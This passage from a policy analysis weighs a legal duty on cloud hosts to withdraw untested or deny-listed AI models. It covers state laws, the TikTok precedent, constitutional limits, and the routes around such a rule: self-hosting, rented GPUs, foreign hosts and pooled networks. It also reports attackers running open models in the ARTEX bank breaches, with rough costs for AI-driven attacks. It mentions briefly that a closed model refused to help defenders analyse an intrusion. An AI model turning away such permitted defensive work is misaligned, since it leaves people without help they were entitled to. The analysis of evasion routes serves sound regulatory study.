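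The coding tool Cursor shows why the chairmen think this is necessary. Its maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on an American provider's servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and property hosts. Neither company broke the law. But if a government put one of those base models on a deny-list, the hosting provider would need to know that Composer 2 or Airbnb's assistant was derived from it. A bill of materials that came with the weights would give the provider that information, unless a dishonest customer left the base model out.

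How quickly a deny-list could take effect depends partly on how long companies need to replace a model. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spends at least $5,000 each. It told investigators that it could switch away from most of them almost immediately, but replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months. If a rule gave hosts only a few days to withdraw a model, some lawful products would break, but a six-month deadline would leave an attacker plenty of time.

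According to Bot Mutiny, the report makes 12 recommendations, including systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver. The recommendations bind no one until Congress or an agency acts. Because they sort models by country of origin, they would cover a harmless Qwen model but not a dangerous American one. The administration's disclosure plan also sorts models by origin. According to a Reuters story on ChinaTechNews.com, the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies like Airbnb name the Chinese models they use on their websites, but it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

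### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments. They must also report serious incidents to the state. A host that trained nothing is not a developer, however many people use the model through its service. Light fine-tuning does not make it one, because the host itself would have to use more than 10^26 operations.

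New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large developers. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Neither law requires a model to reach a minimum score before release. Both use the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, and K3 probably falls below it, so neither law would probably cover K3 even if Moonshot cooperated.

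### The TikTok law, a duty on hosts that Congress has passed

The closest American precedent is an April 2024 law that banned app stores and internet hosting services from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law placed the duty on companies like Apple, Google and Oracle, not on the app's users, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user a company enabled to keep using it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

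TikTok shut down in the United States the following night, shortly before the law took effect, because the companies it depended on would not risk the penalties. It came back within a day, after Trump promised not to enforce the ban, and he then postponed enforcement repeatedly. A duty on hosts can therefore work quickly when the penalty is large and the service is easy to recognise. But it depends on the government's willingness to enforce it, and a frontier model with thousands of business customers would also have defenders who oppose enforcement.

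TikTok runs one service that its users cannot copy, so cutting off its suppliers shut it down for nearly everyone at once. The same approach would remove K3 from its American hosts, but other copies of the model would remain.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Is a test required? | Does it cover a host serving an unmodified foreign model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
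| Chinese filing rules | Providers of services to the public | Offering a service that can influence opinion | Yes, mainly of content | Yes, if it serves the public in China |
| EU AI Act | The model's provider | Placing a model on the market, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Normally not |
| US remote-access rule | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Large-scale computing for Chinese and certain other companies | No | Only if its customers meet the test |
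| 2024 US identification proposal | Cloud firms and their resellers | A foreign customer opens an account | No | Probably not for managed endpoints |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large developers | Training with more than 10^26 operations | No pass mark, but developers publish their assessments | No |
| TikTok law | App stores and hosting services | Control by a foreign adversary | No | No, because it covers apps and websites |

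China's rules apply to inference providers but require the wrong kind of test for this purpose, while the EU's rules require the right kind of test but apply to the wrong companies. American rules show that the US government is willing to make infrastructure companies investigate their customers and to make hosts drop a product, but it has not yet tied either duty to the result of a safety test.

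### What new American powers a host rule would need

The Commerce Department could probably act against some Chinese models without Congress. A 2019 executive order lets it block transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, and the department used that power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But the power depends on where a product comes from, so it would not cover an untested model from Meta. It would also not resolve Peter Harrell's doubt about downloads, which may count as exempt transfers of information.

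Export law does not cover a host that runs published weights in Virginia for American customers, because nothing leaves the country. The June 2026 order on frontier AI cannot, under its own terms, be used as a basis for compulsory licensing. A rule for models of every origin therefore needs a statute. The statute would have to define hosts, preferably as carefully as Z.ai's licence does, and specify whether a foreign host with American customers is covered. It would also have to authorise an agency to test models, order their removal, inspect catalogues and fine companies that disobey. Congress would need to spell these powers out, because the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic importance in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in *Loper Bright* (2024).

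Opponents would then turn to the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech. Model weights are harder to classify as speech, since a training process sets them and no person can read them as a message. A duty on hosts is also easier to defend than a ban on release, because it leaves everyone free to publish, download and study the files. But hosts could argue that choosing which models to offer is an editorial decision, and customers could argue that the law cuts them off from a source of information.

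An allow-list is more vulnerable to this challenge than a deny-list. If a court treated the allow-list as a licence to speak, the government would have to meet the conditions of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide within a short fixed period and go to court quickly to defend a refusal. An open-ended wait for an underfunded testing agency would almost certainly fail that standard, so the Constitution may require the deadline discussed earlier. A test of whether a model can build a working attack is much more likely to survive in an American court than one resembling China's questions about political content.

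The TikTok decision supports a host rule less than it might seem to, because the Court relied on the danger that China would collect data on 170 million American users. When an American host runs a Chinese model, the prompts need not go to China, and according to IANS the House committees themselves said that running the models in the United States greatly reduces this risk. The government would have to justify a host rule by what the model can do, with evidence strong enough to persuade a judge. CAISI's published evaluations would be the natural place to start, though they cover cyber capabilities much better than biology.

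A law that let inspectors read a host's customer records would have to give the host a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand because it gave hotel owners no such chance. Prompts have further protection under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what companies that serve the public may reveal to the government about the contents of customers' communications. Congress would probably have to write an exception to that law to require hosts to report suspicious prompts. Inspectors would not need customer records or prompts to check a host's catalogue against a list of tested models.

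## Who would remain outside a rule on hosts

Even if every American host obeyed the law and withdrew a model that had failed its test, people could still run it on their own machines, rent machines to run it on, or buy access abroad. The fifth premise is that this remaining use is small or harmless enough. Measuring how much use remains can't by itself test this premise, because a few users can do most of the damage.

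### Coverage of use and prevention of harm

The table uses invented numbers for a model with 100,000 users who all use it equally. Nearly all are harmless. Some are opportunists, who would misuse the model if that were cheap and easy. A few are determined attackers, who want this model for a particular purpose and will put up with cost and delay. The numbers assume that the hosts under the duty block the model perfectly.

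| Group | Users | Share of all harm | Share using covered hosts | Share of blocked users who move elsewhere | Share of the group's harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 99,000 | 0% | 90% | Any | None to prevent |
| Opportunists | 900 | 40% | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| Determined attackers | 100 | 60% | 50% | 90% | 5% |

The rule covers 90% of use, but the harm it prevents is only

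40% × 63% + 60% × 5% ≈ 28%

If opportunists caused 90% of the harm, the figure would be 57%. Bringing every opportunist under the rule would raise the original 28% to only 31%. Making the alternatives harder to use, so that 45% of blocked determined attackers switched to them rather than 90%, would raise it to about 42%. Once coverage is high, a government may therefore gain more by making the alternatives harder to use than by adding the last few hosts.

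Even 28% is generous, because an attacker who loses one model can switch to a permitted one that is nearly as good.

The same example gives a rough estimate of how the rule would affect ordinary users. It takes hosted access away from 89,100 of them and stops 572 people from misusing the model, so about 156 ordinary users lose access for each person stopped. Most of these users lose little, since many other models can summarise an insurance contract.

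### The routes that stay open

| Route | Cost of using Kimi K3 | Who could afford it | Other levers for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | About $100,000 or more for the full model | Large companies, universities, governments, well-funded criminals | Industry supervisors, liability for harm, export controls on chips |
| Rented GPUs | About $54 an hour for a suitable server | Almost anyone with the skill to set it up | Identity checks and records at the rental firm |
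| A foreign host | About $15 per million output tokens | Almost anyone | Pressure through data-centre owners and chip suppliers, or agreements with other states |
| The developer's own service | $15 per million output tokens | Almost anyone, when the developer has capacity | Sanctions, blocked payments, an agreement with China |
| Pooled private machines | Impractical for K3 so far, very cheap for small models | Almost anyone | Duties on the company that assigns the work |

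Most organisations that own their hardware are not a concern. A bank that runs K3 on its own servers already answers to a supervisor, which could ask for a list of its models and their test results. That approach does not work with a criminal group or a foreign government. Firms that rent out hardware have a wider mix of customers, and although they cannot normally see which model a customer runs, they can record who the customer is.

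The developer's own service may become less of a problem. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If China also stopped developers from publishing the weights, American hosts would have no new Chinese models to serve, and the rule would apply to far fewer models.

Networks that pool private machines could eventually remove the host. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which owners of idle GPUs sell inference to strangers. A gateway program passes each request to a machine that has the right model loaded. Owners might cheat by running a smaller model, and checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it again. The network therefore holds back each owner's earnings for a period such as a week, repeats a few randomly chosen jobs, and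 confiscates the held earnings of anyone it catches. In the paper's example, repeating about 0.3 jobs per owner per day is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

An early version, BeeNet, is already running, at a published price of about $0.08 per million output tokens. Its designers are aiming first at models that fit on one consumer GPU, but K3's files would fill at least 65 consumer GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. If every token had to pass through 65 homes in turn and each step took 20 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 22 minutes, even if the computing took no time.

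Attackers also have a reason to avoid such a network, because the owner of an ordinary machine can read the prompts it receives. The gateway would also give a regulator a convenient place to intervene. It signs a record of every job that includes a hash of the model's weights, so the law could require it to accept only models on a list. This works while one company runs the gateway. Lin and Zhang plan to hand control to the participants in stages, after which there might be nobody to receive an order, as happened with file-sharing.

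### How attackers have run open models

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from South Korean banks and other financial firms using ARTEX, an open-source tool whose AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. By 14 October, the country's Financial Services Commission had linked suspected AI attacks to breaches at 16 firms that exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. One person may not have carried out all the attacks. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that police were still considering both an individual and an organised group.

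ARTEX contains no AI model, so its users have to connect one. The security firm CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the main model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions with a coding tool.

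The attacker probably used a hosted copy of DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek via the likely LLM API proxy/reseller", followed by the name of a website. Both the route and the nature of the website are therefore uncertain. If the website is a reseller, it may have run the model itself or bought access from DeepSeek or one of the many other hosts. How the attacker reached GLM-5.3 is unknown.

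This case supports the idea that attackers use hosts, but an American testing rule might well have missed it. V4.1-Flash may be too small to count as frontier-scale. If the reseller bought access from DeepSeek in China, no American host was involved. If it bought access from an American host, that host's customer would have been the reseller rather than the attacker. An identification duty would therefore have to cover resellers, or require them to pass on their customers' identities.

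Better records might have helped the police. Most of the 28 internet addresses they had connected to the attacks by 8 October were used to hide the attacker's real traces. The best clues came from files the attacker had left open on a server, including a request for help with a résumé, and even those contained contradictory ages.

Later in October, CrowdStrike reported a larger campaign that used the same tool. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) says a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX and DeepSeek to target more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence firms. The summary of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". That wording suggests the group paid for at least one of the models as a service, but it does not show how the group ran DeepSeek.

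The South Korean security firm Genians found that North Korea's Kimsuky hacking group runs language models offline on its own systems and uses generative AI to write phishing documents, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). The size of those models is unclear, but writing a convincing fake investment memo does not require a model like K3. A rule on hosts would not affect this use because the group runs the models itself.

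Three cases cannot show what share of misuse goes through hosts. They are also a skewed sample, because a careless attacker who uses outside services leaves more evidence than a careful one who runs a model offline.

ARTEX shows that withdrawing published code may not end its use. Its author withdrew the code on 8 October, but five weeks later the FBI warned that copies and a paid edition were still in use, as YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports. One packaged copy contained a backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. Unofficial copies of a banned AI model could carry similar risks, which gives some support to MacCarthy's expectation that ordinary companies would avoid them, although people still downloaded the ARTEX copy about 9,000 times.

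### How much computing an attack needs

Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs only a few good answers, which take little computing. A duty on hosts would add some inconvenience and perhaps create a record of a GPU rental, but it would not prevent that person from getting the answers.

A cyberattack usually needs more tokens. In the British and American test of K3, one attempt on the simulated corporate network could use up to 100 million. The server that Openzeka measured could produce that many in about 16 hours at full load, and renting it for that time would cost about $850. Attacking 200 such networks would take 12 of these servers about 11 days and cost roughly $171,000. These estimates are high because they treat every token as output, while many of the tokens an agent uses are input that it reads. A state could easily pay this much, and a criminal group might be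 able to.

At that scale, an attacker who keeps rented servers busy pays about as much as a host would charge. Hosts save far more money for someone who needs a steady supply of tokens but cannot fill a server. Consider a small gang with a single agent working around the clock at the speed Openzeka measured for one user:

- **Tokens per day:** 101 × 86,400 seconds = about 8.7 million
- **Through a host:** 8.7 × $15 = about $131 a day
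- **On a rented server:** $53.92 × 24 = about $1,294 a day

The comparison again leaves out input tokens, which would raise the host's bill. Even so, losing hosted access could make the gang's computing several times more expensive. That would make a crime with thin profits unprofitable, but not a theft worth millions.

The crimes that depend most on hosts are therefore those that need a highly capable model, run for weeks, and earn modest sums from each victim. Examples might include break-ins at many small companies and long-running fraud by agents that adapt to each victim. The Korean attacker apparently used a reseller, which fits this pattern.

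An attacker who needs a large volume of simple work doesn't have to depend on hosts, because a small model can do it. A million fraudulent messages of 300 tokens each would total 300 million tokens. A home GPU producing 400 tokens per second, one of the rates in Lin and Zhang's cost examples, would generate them in less than nine days.

Attackers also don't need the best model when their targets are poorly secured. Park reports that South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October. Fixing these deficiencies would hinder attackers whichever model they used and wherever they ran it.

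### Whether use would move abroad

Gomes argues that when governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to unapproved tools and to providers outside Western regulation, where their activity is harder to monitor. A supervised alternative, such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised access, would keep more of them under oversight, though people who specifically want to avoid it would still leave.

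Gomes's evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not how often. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That case concerns the supply of hardware and does not show how many customers of a closed service would look for another one. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but a single suspected employee would be enough to put an organisation in that group.

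American companies would probably not move to foreign hosts in large numbers. The insurer would have little reason to send contracts to an unfamiliar foreign host when its American host offered an approved model at a similar price. Foreign customers of American hosts are more likely to leave. A company in Brazil that wants K3 could switch to Alibaba Cloud, and the American host would then lose a customer without any reduction in the model's use.

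Hosting outside the United States and China appears to be limited. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found cloud regions (clusters of data centres open to public customers) with GPUs in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and all other countries had 52. Another estimate puts the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters, China's at about 15%, and all other countries' at about 10%. These figures describe total capacity, not the capacity available to serve K3.

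Listings on OpenRouter suggest a similar concentration. The Italian site AI-Radar reports that sixteen companies offered GLM-5.2 there, all operating from the United States, Singapore or China. The count comes from a Reddit user and leaves out hosts that OpenRouter does not list. If the count is roughly right, an American rule would also determine whether many European customers could use a model through a host, although they have no vote on it.

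Foreign hosting capacity could grow quickly. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick write that companies are installing American-designed chips in data centres in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that China cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. Foreign hosts therefore depend on American suppliers for now. The remote-access rule already uses that dependence to control who gets computing power. A similar licence condition could require data centres to prevent their hosts from offering models that failed testing, but it would also give foreign buyers another reason to look for other chip suppliers.

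A shortage of foreign capacity would restrain businesses much more than attackers. Thousands of companies cannot all move to a host with no spare servers, but one attacker needs only a small share of one server. Even if little usage moved abroad, the users who moved could therefore include most of the people the rule was meant to stop.

### What agreement between states could change

An agreement could cover most commercial hosting without including every country. The United States and China alone have nearly half of the cloud regions with GPUs. China's participation would matter most for a model like K3, because it would bring in Moonshot's own service and Chinese clouds. If several countries accepted the same test result, hosts would gain less by moving, and developers would not have to repeat the test in each market.

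Just Security suggested that a neutral international agency do the testing, so that governments would accept its results. It proposed that Washington invite China to help design the agency at the two countries' AI talks planned for September 2026. Both governments have some reason to cooperate, since Chinese banks are as exposed to cyberattacks as American ones. But each would worry that the other was using the test to keep out competitors. Testers who found a dangerous ability would also learn something of interest to a military or intelligence service.

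Even under a broad agreement, small hosts would remain in countries that had not joined. They could not serve the world's businesses but could serve a few hundred criminals at a high price. Members could require payment firms and data centres to refuse these hosts, much as banks refuse customers under sanctions. This would raise the criminals' costs but not cut off their access completely.

Gomes goes further and proposes an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with controls built into chips. The controls could verify what a chip was running, or limit how much computing it did for unapproved work. They could cover self-hosting and GPU rental, which a duty on hosts cannot. However, they would not affect the many chips already in use without them, and people who run harmless private models would have to accept much closer supervision. The comparison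 with nuclear inspections is also imperfect, because inspectors can count stocks of uranium, but anyone with a file of weights can copy it.

### Defenders who depend on hosts

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion after a closed model had refused. A rule on hosts would not have affected Hugging Face, which had the machines and staff to run the model itself, but a hospital or small bank in the same position would probably have needed a host. Under an allow-list with a 30-day test, hosts could not have offered GLM-5.2, published on 16 June, until 16 July, or at all if it had failed. An organisation attacked in early July could have tried an older approved model or rented GPUs. Setting up an unfamiliar model on rented machines is a poor use of staff time during an intrusion, while an attacker can prepare weeks in advance.

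A deny-list would have left GLM-5.2 available unless an authority had already listed it. Mandatory filters could have blocked the analysis, as the closed model's safeguards did.

Many defenders may come to rely on hosted models, as South Korea's response to the bank breaches shows. Lee reports that regulators are considering easing the country's network separation rules, which limit banks' use of outside online services, so that banks can use external AI to find weaknesses sooner. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission told parliament there was no choice but to use AI against AI attacks. Few of the smaller banks are likely to own servers that can run a frontier-scale model.

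A filtering duty would need an exception for verified defenders, which could also cover access to restricted models. Hospitals, banks, utilities and security firms would register before an emergency, and hosts could then give them access to models that are untested or have failed testing, with the filters relaxed and full records kept. Small organisations that never register could hire a security firm that has. The exception should cover only systems that the organisation owns or has permission to examine. Access would have to begin within hours, because an organisation whose network is under attack can't wait a week for a permit.

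Claiming to be a defender can't be enough to qualify. The Korean attacker asked an AI tool to write a security researcher's résumé, and ARTEX's developer says ARTEX was meant for learning and authorised testing. The registrar should therefore check the organisation and its contracts rather than rely on a person's job title.

Attackers could also break into a verified company and use its access. In one of the ARTEX attacks described by YAC News, a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts. A security firm with access to a restricted model would be an equally attractive target, so hosts would need to cap each exempt customer's usage and investigate sudden changes in its activity.
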